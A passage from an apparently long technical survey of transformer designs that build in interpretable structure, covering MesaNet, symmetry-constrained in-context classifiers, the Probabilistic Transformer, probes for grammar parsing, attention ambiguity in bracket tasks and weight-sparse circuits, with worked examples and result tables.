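The solver is conjugate gradient. Unlike the traffic-forecasting network, MesaNet computes the solver's step constants separately for each problem. Training can change the keys, values, penalties and forgetting rates, but it cannot turn the solver into a different algorithm. For any input, anyone can also check how close the head came to solving its equation. LISTA and CRATE offer no comparable guarantee.

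The team trained models with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text and changed only the layer that moves information between positions. The closest competitor was Gated DeltaNet, whose heads take one gradient step per token instead of solving the whole problem. Average perplexity over six text collections was 13.79 for MesaNet and 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet, an improvement of 0.6 per cent. An ordinary transformer did about as well as MesaNet. On other tests, the scores were:

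| Test | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs long context | 44.8 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Reasoning that needs only nearby words | 50.8 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| Recalling facts from the input | 39.5 | 41.8 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words, from 100 examples | 8.9 | 10.1 | 7.0 |

The solver helped most where the model had to learn or retrieve something from its input. The transformer was still more than ten points ahead on recall. It keeps every earlier token available, while MesaNet compresses them into fixed-size matrices. MesaNet also predicted early tokens in a passage better than the transformer, and later tokens worse.

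### Solver steps and computing cost

MesaNet was trained with 30 solver steps per head. Using fewer steps in every head after training made its predictions worse, especially late in a passage. In most layers, one or two heads had equations that became harder to solve as the text got longer, while the others stayed easy. The team therefore let each head stop once its error fell below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the model predicted text as well as it did with 30 steps, using about nine on average.

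The most accurate version of a LISTA-style network was sometimes a poor implementation of its algorithm. In MesaNet, by contrast, predictions improved as the solution became more exact, at least up to 30 steps, perhaps partly because the rest of the network had adapted to a nearly exact solver during training.

A mesa-layer whose solver takes k steps needs roughly k times as much arithmetic as a layer of linear attention. Training speed on current chips was still competitive with the alternatives, as was the speed of generating text, which depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. Von Oswald and colleagues nevertheless call the extra computation the model's biggest shortcoming.

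### What a head fits and what its keys mean

In the regression example, the keys are the inputs x and the values are the answers y, so "the head fits a line to the examples" is a complete explanation. In a language model, the same statement leaves most of what the head does unexplained, because the keys and values are learned functions of token vectors that earlier layers have already changed. A head might be fitting a map from nouns to the adjectives that describe them, or between two features that have no name, and the equation would look the same. The team similarly notes that training discovers the objectives in MesaNet but not the optimisers.

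The equation does not determine the keys. If every key and query in the small example doubles, the fitted Φ halves, and the prediction is still 6. When the keys and queries are vectors and the penalty is close to zero, they could all be multiplied by the same invertible matrix without affecting the output. Two networks could therefore compute the same thing with keys that look unrelated. To find out what a MesaNet head does with a sentence, a researcher would still have to study its keys and values with probes and interventions, as in an ordinary transformer.

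### Enforcing the symmetries of a task

*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, ICML 2026) sets out to remove the same obstacle, arbitrary coordinates. Each prompt in its classification task has 64 labelled points, with seven features each, in three classes. Each class has a hidden direction, new for each prompt, and a point belongs to the class whose direction it matches best. The label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the query's label starts as all zeros.

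The order of the features and the names of the classes are arbitrary in this task. Swapping features 2 and 5 in every point leaves the right answer unchanged, and swapping the names of two classes swaps those names in the answer. An ordinary transformer can respect these symmetries in its answers while storing the data internally in some scrambled form.

To prevent this, Lutz's team shuffles the features and the labels at random before the attention step in every layer, and undoes the shuffle afterwards:

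Z_next = Z + Attention(ZP)Pᵀ

Z holds the features and labels of all the points, and P is the shuffle. A fixed shuffle would have no effect, because the weights could absorb it. A new one on every pass favours weights that work equally well in any order. If a matrix is completely unaffected by such shuffles, its feature block has one number repeated along the diagonal and another number everywhere else. The label block has the same form, and each block that mixes features with labels repeats a single number. The symmetry therefore reduces a matrix of 100 entries to six free numbers, but it does not specify which algorithm the weights implement.

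Training brought three of the six close to zero. A fourth almost exactly subtracted the average over the classes from each label vector, which left two numbers to explain in each matrix.

### The coupled rule for features and labels

With these simplified matrices, each layer carries out three operations:

A = softmax(αX̃Xᵀ + γỸYᵀ)

X̃_next = X̃ + α′AX

Ỹ_next = Ỹ + γ′AY

X and Y hold the features and labels of the examples, and X̃ and Ỹ also include the query. The labels on the right-hand sides of the first and third lines have the class average removed. The first line makes each point attend to examples with similar features or labels. The other two lines move its features and label towards the averages of the points it attends to.

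A case with one feature and two classes shows how the parts interact. One example lies at 1 in class A, another lies at −1 in class B, and the query lies at 0.5, with α = 1, γ = 5 and α′ = γ′ = 0.1. In the first layer, the query has no label, so only the features matter, and the query gives the class A example a weight of 0.73. The query's feature moves to 0.55 and its label shifts slightly towards A. Each example attends almost entirely to itself, so the two move out to 1.10 and −1.10. In the second layer, the weight rises to 0.81 because the query is closer to class A, the classes are further apart, and the query's label now adds to the match.

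The process resembles mean shift, a classical clustering method that repeatedly moves each point towards the average of its neighbours. Here the labels help determine which points count as neighbours.

Lutz and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the query keeps moving further towards its correct class. One condition is that any two examples of that class match each other better than either matches an example of another class. This condition will almost never hold for 64 random points in seven dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that the rule can classify well-separated groups, but it doesn't explain the accuracy on the prompts used in training.

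### Tests of the constrained network and the extracted rule

The rule comes from the constrained networks, so the team had to check whether ordinary networks behave the same way. The team compared three things on the same prompts: the probability given to the correct class, how the output responds to small changes in the query, and how each example influences the output. The rank correlation between constrained and unconstrained networks was above 0.95 for the response to the query and about 0.8 for the influence of the examples. Two unconstrained networks trained from different random starts agreed about as well with each other. When the prompts differed, the correlations were close to zero.

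The probabilities matched with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. This figure compares averages over five training runs of each type, so it does not reflect differences between individual networks. The two types were also equally accurate across different numbers of layers, features and examples, so the constraint did not visibly reduce accuracy on this task.

With three numbers per matrix, the extracted rule matched the ordinary transformer's outputs as well as the constrained network did, with an R² of about 0.96. The equations above fix the number that removes the class average, which lowered the R² to about 0.9 and left about a tenth of the variation in the outputs unexplained.

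All of these tests measure how outputs depend on inputs. Two networks that gave identical answers to every possible prompt would also respond identically to small changes in the prompt, even if they computed their answers differently. The tests therefore make it plausible that an ordinary network moves its examples in the same way, but they don't show that it does. A more direct test would look for a change of coordinates that turns the ordinary network's hidden vectors into the ones the rule predicts, then edit those vectors and check whether the later layers respond as predicted.

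The same matrix structure appeared when the team trained constrained networks on other tasks, including one in which 30 per cent of the labels were wrong and another in which each point belonged to the class with the nearest centre. In simulations, the rule also separated nested rings, but the team found no setting that could reliably separate two intertwined spirals.

The networks were very simple, with one attention head per layer and no MLPs or layer normalisation. Several heads could follow different rules at once, and an MLP could change the features in ways that no average of examples can. The method also needs a task with known symmetries. The coordinates of a language model's token vectors are not obviously interchangeable, so it is unclear what a designer would shuffle.

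### Why a built-in gradient step would have been the wrong choice

Lutz and colleagues call gradient descent a "misleading abstraction" for this task. In their notation, ignoring the softmax, gradient descent on a linear model roughly corresponds to α′ = 0 and γ = 0. The features would stay fixed, attention would depend only on the features, and only the labels would change from layer to layer. Training did not converge to this solution, although the symmetry constraint allowed it.

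In the regression results, GD++ also changes the inputs from layer to layer, and it fitted trained networks better than plain gradient descent did. But its changes depend only on the other inputs, while the classification rule also uses the labels to update the features.

A designer who started from the regression results might have built gradient descent into every layer, fixing both numbers at zero. Training would still have found usable step sizes, and the network might have classified well. But the designer could not have told from the learned constants that a less restricted network moves its examples around.

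Prompts with unlabelled examples would show the difference. An unlabelled point has no error to reduce, so gradient descent on the labelled examples ignores it. Under the coupled rule, it still affects the averages that other points move towards. Lutz and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts with eight labelled points and up to 120 unlabelled ones, drawn from slightly separated classes. Its accuracy rose from about 75 per cent without unlabelled points to more than 80 per cent with them, while logistic regression, which uses only the labelled points, did not improve. When they replaced the unlabelled points with random noise, the transformer lost its advantage.

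## Parsing: built-in probabilistic inference and probes for grammar

Like regression prompts, sentences generated at random from a known grammar have an exact best answer to compare a network's output with. Given the grammar's rules and their probabilities, the classical inside-outside algorithm gives the best possible prediction for a missing word. Several researchers have looked for this algorithm in ordinary transformers. Others turned a different kind of probabilistic parsing into a network and found that it looked a lot like a transformer.

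### Hidden labels and head words

In dependency grammar, each word depends on another word, its head. In "they fish", the head of "they" is the verb "fish". *Probabilistic Transformer* (Wu and Tu, 2023) starts with a statistical model of this structure. Each word has a hidden label, one of d values that work roughly like parts of speech, and a hidden head, the position of another word. Training sets two tables of scores. S(w, a) is the score for giving word w the label a, and T(a, b) is the score for a word with label a having a head with label b. The probability of an assignment of labels and heads to all the words is proportional to the exponential of its total score, which makes the model a conditional random field.

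Exact probabilities would require a sum over every combination of labels and heads. Mean-field inference avoids this by keeping a separate distribution for each unknown and repeatedly adjusting it to fit the current distributions of the others. Let Qᵢ(a) be the probability that word i has label a, and Pᵢ(j) the probability that its head is word j. Qᵢ starts from the scores in S alone, and each iteration computes:

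Fᵢ(j) = Σ Qᵢ(a) Qⱼ(b) T(a, b), summed over a and b

Pᵢ(j) ∝ exp(Fᵢ(j))

Gᵢ(a) = Σ [Pᵢ(j) Qⱼ(b) T(a, b) + Pⱼ(i) Qⱼ(b) T(b, a)], summed over j and b

Qᵢ(a) ∝ exp(S(wᵢ, a) + Gᵢ(a))

The first two lines estimate the heads from the labels. The last two estimate each word's label from its likely head and from the words that probably depend on it.

### One update for "they fish"

Suppose there are two labels, noun and verb. S gives "they" a score of 2 as a noun and 0 as a verb, and gives "fish" 0 for both, so "they" starts as a noun with probability 0.88 and "fish" with probability 0.5. T is 2 for a noun whose head is a verb and 0 otherwise. With only two words, each would have to be the other's head, so the example includes Wu and Tu's optional root node, to which the main word of a sentence attaches. Attaching to the root scores 1 for a verb and 0 for a noun.

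For "they", the score for "fish" as head is 0.88 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.88, and the score for the root is 0.12. These become probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32. For "fish", the probabilities are 0.41 for "they" and 0.59 for the root. The evidence about the label of "fish" is then:

| Source | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 0 | 0 |
| Its possible heads | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| "They", which may depend on it | 0 | 1.20 |
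| Total | 0.10 | 1.79 |

After softmax, "fish" is a verb with probability 0.85. In the next iteration, the probability that "fish" is the head of "they" rises from 0.68 to 0.80.

### How the update resembles attention

Wu and Tu write T as the product UVᵀ of two narrow matrices. Most of the update then lines up with an attention head:

| Mean-field inference | Attention |
|---|---|
| Label distribution Qᵢ | Token vector |
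| QᵢU and QⱼV | Query and key |
| Fᵢ(j) | Match score |
| Pᵢ(j) | Attention weight |
| Sum of Pᵢ(j) QⱼV over j | Weighted sum of values |
| Multiplication by Uᵀ | Output matrix |

Several score tables, each with its own set of heads, give the equivalent of multi-head attention. Unlike a transformer, the model does not let a word be its own head, and it uses U for both queries and outputs and V for both keys and values. Every iteration uses the same matrices and adds the original scores S again where a transformer would add to the residual stream. The basic model has no MLP, but Wu and Tu describe a version with hidden topic variables whose update resembles an MLP.

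The table covers only the first half of Gᵢ. For the second half, Wu and Tu assume that T is symmetric and conclude that P is too, which would make the two halves equal. But P need not be symmetric, because softmax normalises each word's weights separately. For example, if three words have a score of 2 between words 1 and 2 and 0 for the other pairs, word 1 gives word 3 a weight of 0.12, while word 3 gives word 1 a weight of 0.5. So an ordinary attention head has no exact counterpart to the evidence that a word receives from its dependents, which was the largest entry in the table for "fish". Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Probabilistic Transformer for Time Series Modeling*, call the two computations "mathematically equivalent", but "similar" would be more accurate.

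### What the trained model infers

LISTA and CRATE could drift away from their algorithms during training. The Probabilistic Transformer can drift less, because any values of S and T define a conditional random field and the network always runs the same updates on it. However, it may stop before the updates converge. Wu and Tu's best models used one to five iterations, and the one for two-way sentiment classification used a single iteration.

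The updates also differ from textbook mean-field inference because Wu and Tu by default multiply the scores Fᵢ(j) by the number of labels, d. They do this because they found that the head distributions otherwise tended to be nearly uniform. Their language models had 384 labels. If such a model gives a word's two candidate heads probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the same scores without the multiplication would give 0.503 and 0.497. The model's head probabilities are therefore a poor guide to how strongly the underlying probabilistic model favours each head.

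This matters for the one example Wu and Tu examine closely, a sentence parsed by a model trained to fill in missing words. Nearly all the heads the model chose had probabilities close to 1. It sensibly linked "she" with "said", but most of the other links did not match the dependencies linguists would draw. The structure guarantees that Pᵢ(j) acts as a belief about heads inside the model, but the training objective did not require those heads to be grammatical.

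### Results in 2023 and what came next

Wu and Tu tuned both kinds of model separately for most tasks and averaged five runs. For perplexity, lower is better.

| Task | Standard transformer | Probabilistic Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing words, Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Missing words, BLLIP (perplexity) | 101.9 | 123.2 |
| Parts of speech, Penn Treebank (%) | 96.4 | 96.3 |
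| Parts of speech, Universal Dependencies (%) | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Named entities (F1 score) | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment, two classes (%) | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Sentiment, five classes (%) | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| New combinations of known grammar, COGS (%) | 82.1 | 84.6 |

The Probabilistic Transformer usually had between a fifth and a half as many parameters as the ordinary transformer. It was worst at predicting missing words, the task closest to how people train language models, and was about three times slower at it. The datasets had roughly 10,000 to 60,000 training sentences. With more than 100,000, the model fell clearly behind the ordinary transformer, and Wu and Tu suspected that the missing MLP was one reason.

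Kuang, Wu and Tu (2026), in *Scaling Probabilistic Transformer via Efficient Cross-Scale Hyperparameter Transfer*, have since trained versions that include the topic variables and have up to 400 million parameters. The model has six extra settings that interact with the learning rate, which had made large versions impractical to tune. Kuang and colleagues worked out how to rescale the model so that settings found at 17 million parameters also suit larger sizes. To test this, they trained a larger model with 62 random variations of the transferred settings, and the best variation lowered the loss by only 0.4 per cent.

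At equal parameter counts, the model predicted missing words better than BERT, a standard transformer, trained on the same text. But it does more computation per parameter because it reuses its parameters in every iteration. The Universal Transformer, which also reuses its layers but has no probabilistic derivation, did better still. This comparison is fairer, and it suggests that the gain over BERT came from sharing parameters and that the probabilistic structure reduced accuracy somewhat. Training is also slow because the model can't use FlashAttention, a standard fast implementation of attention.

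Xiong and colleagues used a two-dimensional version of the model for time series and built known patterns into its graph. On artificial data with a fixed delay between channels, adding that delay to the graph cut the squared error from 0.261 to 0.219 with 150 training examples, and from 0.0026 to 0.0023 with 15,000. On real data, adding a smooth trend helped a little on three of the datasets when the model trained on 5 per cent of the data, but made almost no consistent difference when it trained on all the data. They also deleted links between unrelated channels. This changed almost nothing, so they infer that the unrestricted model had already learned to ignore them.

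In a talk also called *Probabilistic Transformer*, Tu said that the model had inspired a method for ordinary transformer language models. The method stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for only a few layers, and can make text generation up to 26 times faster.

### Inside-outside on a small grammar

The inside-outside algorithm works with phrases instead of heads. A probabilistic context-free grammar generates a sentence by starting from one symbol and repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules with fixed probabilities. In this small example, every sentence S consists of two pairs of letters:

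| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → X Y, S → Y X | 0.45 each |
| S → X X, S → Y Y | 0.05 each |
| X → a b, X → b a | 0.5 each |
| Y → a a, Y → b b | 0.5 each |

The task is to predict the fourth letter of a string that begins a b b. The third letter alone doesn't help, because b can begin either an X or a Y.

The inside pass works upwards from the letters. For each stretch of the sentence, it calculates the probability that a given symbol would generate that stretch:

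inside(z, i to j) = Σ p(z → u v) × inside(u, i to k) × inside(v, k+1 to j)

The sum covers every rule for z and every split point k in the stretch. For the first two letters, X gets 0.5 and Y gets 0. If a and b each have weight 0.5 for the missing letter, X and Y both get 0.25 for the last two letters, so the inside pass doesn't distinguish them.

The outside pass works downwards and calculates the probability of everything around a stretch, assuming that a given symbol fills it. For the last pair, this is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 for Y and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for X. Multiplying by the probabilities of the pair rules gives 0.1125 for a final b and 0.0125 for a final a, so b is the best prediction, with probability 0.9.

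Most grammars allow phrases of different lengths, so a sentence can have a huge number of possible trees. The algorithm sums over all of them without listing them, by calculating the values for each stretch of words once and reusing them.

According to *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), earlier probing studies found signs of this kind of computation. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that transformers simulate a procedure that combines results for shorter stretches of text, and a 2023 study recovered the information that the inside-outside algorithm needs. The paper itself shows how to set the weights of a transformer with repeated layers so that it parses exactly, but it does not show that training finds such weights.

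### Stages of learning in an ordinary transformer

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) followed the process during training. The grammar had three levels of rules, with eight symbols at each level. Each symbol could become one of two pairs or one of 16 triples, so sentences had 8 to 27 tokens and there were 1,872 possible tree shapes. GPT-2-style transformers learned to predict only the last token of each sentence.

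Parley tested them on sentences whose trees contain only triples. These made up one in 8,192 of the training sentences, and Parley describes their shape as "practically unseen". But training used 128 sentences per step, so the final network had seen about 33,000 of them. There are roughly 10¹⁶ such sentences, so memorising the ones it had seen could not explain the results.

The loss fell in steps, and Parley could calculate the expected height of each plateau from the grammar. At a checkpoint from each stage, linear probes tried to recover three hidden symbols of the tree:

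| Stage | Training step | What the network can use | Symbol that becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | The last few tokens, confusing pairs with triples | none |
| 1b | 16,384 | The same tokens, recognising a final triple | Above tokens 22 to 24 |
| 2 | 262,144 | The last nine tokens | Above tokens 19 to 21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | The whole sentence | Above tokens 1 to 9 |

The confusion in the first stage arises because the last two tokens may form a pair or belong to a triple. If the last three tokens and the three just before them (tokens 22 to 24) each match a triple in the grammar, the last three are very likely to be a real triple. The network's loss improved in the same stage that the probe began to recover the symbol above tokens 22 to 24.

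In networks with six and twelve layers, the symbol above the first nine tokens was fully readable by the middle layer. Parley then trained probes at the final position to predict the missing token. Early in the networks' training, the probes improved only over the first few layers. In the fully trained networks, they kept improving through the second half of the layers. Parley places the inside pass before the middle layer and the outside pass after it.

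Three layers were enough for networks trained only on trees made of triples, and each layer added one level of the grammar. With varied trees, a three-layer network never reached the best possible loss, even when Parley made it wider and trained it for about ten million steps. This is consistent with the network needing a second pass, although a harder task could need more layers for other reasons.

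### Present in the network, or used by it?

Parley cut off the later layers and trained a new readout, which is the same as training a probe on an earlier layer. It did not intervene on the activations, so its results show that the network holds the right information, in places and at times consistent with the algorithm, but not that the network follows the algorithm's steps.

The best prediction depends on the symbols above earlier tokens, so any network that makes it must carry information about them in some form. The more informative findings are that a linear probe can read the symbols and that they appear in the expected order.

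The probes also tested for the true symbols, not the probabilities that the inside pass computes. In these grammars, a complete sentence almost always has only one tree shape. A simpler parser that recorded only which symbols are possible, without probabilities, would usually find the same symbols.

The evidence for the outside pass is even weaker, because none of the three probed symbols is above the missing token. The algorithm would first work out which symbol to expect above the last nine tokens, then use that to find the symbol above the last three. Recovering these expectations with probes, in that order, during the second half of the network would be much more specific evidence than a steadily improving prediction.

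Interventions could then test whether the network uses them. Suppose a transformer trained on the small grammar reads a b b. Replacing its record of the first pair with one from a sentence that starts a a should lower the probability of a final b from 0.9 to 0.1. That drop would show that the network uses the symbol, but many parsing methods would pass this test. To test the outside pass, a researcher would change only the network's expectation for the last pair, keeping its record of the first pair the same, and check that the prediction changes to match.

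### Why attention patterns can mislead

Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's evidence came from attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, give a reason to be careful with this kind of evidence. They studied strings of balanced brackets of several types, in which ( { } ) is valid and ( { ) } is not. The usual way to process them is with a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its partner arrives. An attention head that looks at the last unmatched opening bracket would be easy to recognise as part of this method.

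Their main theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer records only the type and depth of each bracket. It relies on the principle that a matched pair should not affect what comes next. If a string contains a thousand copies of the same pair and each leaves even a small trace in the second layer's attention output, the traces add up. Layer normalisation then shrinks the total to a fixed length, and the information about any unmatched bracket almost disappears. For the network to be right on strings of any length, the contributions of the two brackets in a pair must therefore cancel.

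Attention can satisfy this in many ways. For example, the closing bracket can get half as much attention as its partner if its value vector points the opposite way from its partner's and is twice as long. The ratio within each pair has to stay the same whichever bracket is attending, but the distribution of attention among pairs can vary.

It can even attend equally to everything. After ( { }, the contributions of the curly brackets cancel and only the round one remains, so the MLP can determine that a closing round bracket may come next. Wen and colleagues prove that such a network can handle strings of any length, and the ones they trained were more than 99 per cent accurate. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted also began with uniform attention and used an MLP for the rest. Someone who looked only at either network's attention pattern would learn nothing about how it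 handles brackets.

A second theorem is similar but concerns weights. A large enough random transformer almost certainly contains a good approximation of any given smaller one, which a researcher could expose by setting some weights to zero. Two networks that compute different things can therefore have an identical weight matrix. The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that trained networks often share matrices in this way.

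For attention, the experiments show that the variety does arise in practice. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All of them were at least 97 per cent accurate on strings like those in training, but most did not have stack-like attention. The researchers then compared 40 networks with different random starting weights on the same string, by adding up the squared differences between their attention patterns:

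| Network | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position information | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position information | 2.27 |
| Fixed first layer | 0.24 |
| Purely random attention patterns | 2.85 |

The standard networks differed from one another almost as much as random patterns do. Wen and colleagues don't extend their warning to methods that study how the parts of a network work together. Parley's probes read the whole residual stream at one position, so they don't depend on any single head having a clear pattern.

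### Does built-in structure remove the ambiguity?

The fixed first layer reduced the differences between networks by about nine-tenths. This makes the attention pattern more predictable, but the designer's choices only selected one group of solutions from the many that work. With the same first layer, changing the learning rate produced a visibly different pattern, and so did other ways of encoding type and depth.

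Wen and colleagues also tried a constraint that doesn't favour any particular attention pattern. They added a penalty to the training loss if putting a balanced string in front of the input changed the network's predictions. A network that solves the task for all lengths incurs no penalty, so this discourages wrong solutions without favouring any particular correct one. The penalty brought the contributions of matched brackets closer to cancelling and improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times longer than those in training.

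The Probabilistic Transformer goes further than either constraint by specifying what each quantity means. The entries of Qᵢ are probabilities of labels, so a change of coordinates can't mix them freely, as it often can in an ordinary transformer. The numbering of the labels is still arbitrary. The updates also don't determine which words should be heads, and Wu and Tu's example suggests that training can produce links that few linguists would recognise. They did not compare the heads assigned by models trained from different random starts. If those models predicted words equally well but assigned different heads, the built-in structure would determine the form of the explanation without making its content any less ambiguous.

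## Constraints that name no algorithm: sparse weights, separate streams and modular addition

Some designs fix much less than the Probabilistic Transformer does. They limit how many connections a network can have, or where each component can write its output, without specifying an algorithm. The network has to learn one during training, and researchers then have to work out what it learned. The random shuffling of features and labels in the in-context learning experiments was a constraint of this kind.

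### Keeping most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, so training can spread one concept over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed nearly all of these connections from GPT-2-style transformers while training them on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations in most places within each block.

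The designers set the number of connections in each matrix, and training determined which ones those were. A removed connection can return, because training still calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use many of the limited connections, so the network tends to store it in a few neurons.

To test whether this makes the models easier to explain, the team wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single entries of a query, key or value, and single entries of the residual stream that a block reads or writes. Its edges are the non-zero weights between those nodes.

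The pruning program learns an on/off switch for every node. It switches a node off by freezing it at its average value over the training text. It minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node it keeps. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

Pruning directly tests whether the circuit is sufficient, since it has to do the task with everything else frozen. To test whether the circuit is necessary, the team froze only the circuit and left the rest running, which severely damaged performance. In a dense model with the same loss on Python code, circuits were about 16 times larger on average than in the sparse model.

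Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have this effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained vision transformer made its circuits slightly larger.

### A circuit for closing strings

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. After the text print("hello, the model has to choose a double quotation mark, and it does so in three steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
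2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is roughly the same at every position, so it always looks for the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value it finds to the last position. A positive value favours a double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

Suppose the query is 5 and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens. Softmax then gives the opening mark a weight of 0.97, so a value of +1 or −1 arrives almost unchanged.

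This circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on ordinary code and found that some, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. One head attends equally to all tokens, so it averages a signal that marks opening brackets. Another head compares that average with a threshold. For example, two opening brackets among eight tokens give an average of 0.25, and one gives 0.125, so a threshold of 0.2 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the model can be expected to close only one bracket by mistake.

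The team tested this on the whole network, without pruning, and it made the predicted mistake on long lists. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. These tests are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because they show that it correctly predicted how the full model would behave on new inputs. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids it by comparing each share with the start marker's, which shrinks at the same rate as the input grows.

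Small circuits still take work to understand. The team spent about a day on each of three circuits and removed leftover nodes by hand. In the bracket circuit, they also rescaled two nodes to make up for redundant parts they had deleted.

### Pruning can find a circuit the model doesn't use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful.

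One task was to complete sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The examples used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender.

The full model chose the right pronoun in 81 per cent of same-gender sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced circuits that almost never chose the right pronoun in those sentences. The pruning program had found a shortcut that the full model did not use.

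Drori also used pruning to look for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95 per cent accurate, while a circuit for the real pronoun task needed about ten nodes. In other circuits, some nodes had different roles before and after pruning.

One cause is the final layer normalisation. Once pruning removes most of the activity, normalisation scales up what is left, so a very weak signal can determine the answer. Preventing this produced larger circuits, but they generalised better in only one of two models.

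Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. He also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, and later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect test, and that their circuits don't pass a stricter one. In the stricter test, researchers replace supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs, and swap activations that are supposed to mean the same thing.

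### Explaining one weight at a time

Both studies began with a chosen task. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead sampled non-zero MLP weights and asked when each one matters (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*). They set a weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model was then given the passages containing those tokens and wrote 100 candidate conditions in Python, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

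They scored each condition by restoring the weight only where the condition holds, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the condition holds cuts that increase to 0.0002, the condition accounts for 80 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 0.0009, the other positions account for 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, and the weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. To rule out vague conditions, they rejected any that held at more than half of all positions.

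The percentages of weights that passed were:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two models trained on simple stories give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture. On the strictest test, the sparse one has about six times as many explainable weights as the other. But 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in the best model fail this test. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, roughly a quarter pass.

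A condition of this kind shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. In the OpenAI model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine input weights, and the conditions partly separate these into weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Someone would still have to explain what later layers do with that neuron. The conditions are also based on only a few neighbouring tokens, so they would miss a weight that matters only inside an open string.

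### Training cost and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but zeros scattered through a matrix save little time. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely to ever match the most capable models.

For a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer non-zero weights makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant makes circuits smaller and the model more capable. However, the team has not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Training on more text made the models better at predicting code but generally made their circuits larger.

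In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team writes that having to train a special model is a downside, which they accept "because it makes the circuits really clean". They would prefer to explain existing models, and have tried to do so with bridges, which are pairs of learned maps that translate a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back. The team trains the sparse model and its bridges together, so that a run that starts in one model and finishes in the other still makes the dense model's predictions.

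In one test, the researchers used a string opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's representation of that mark to a single one. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. This shows that the translated change influences the dense model's answer, but the dense model may compute that answer with a different circuit.

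Less demanding constraints may also work. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports compact circuits in a language model that limits only how many MLP neurons are active at once, and finds that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. Ordinary models may also be easier to interpret than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits directly through them.

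### Separate streams for attention and MLPs

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, left the number of connections alone and restricted where components can write. They split the residual stream into a token stream t and a context stream c:

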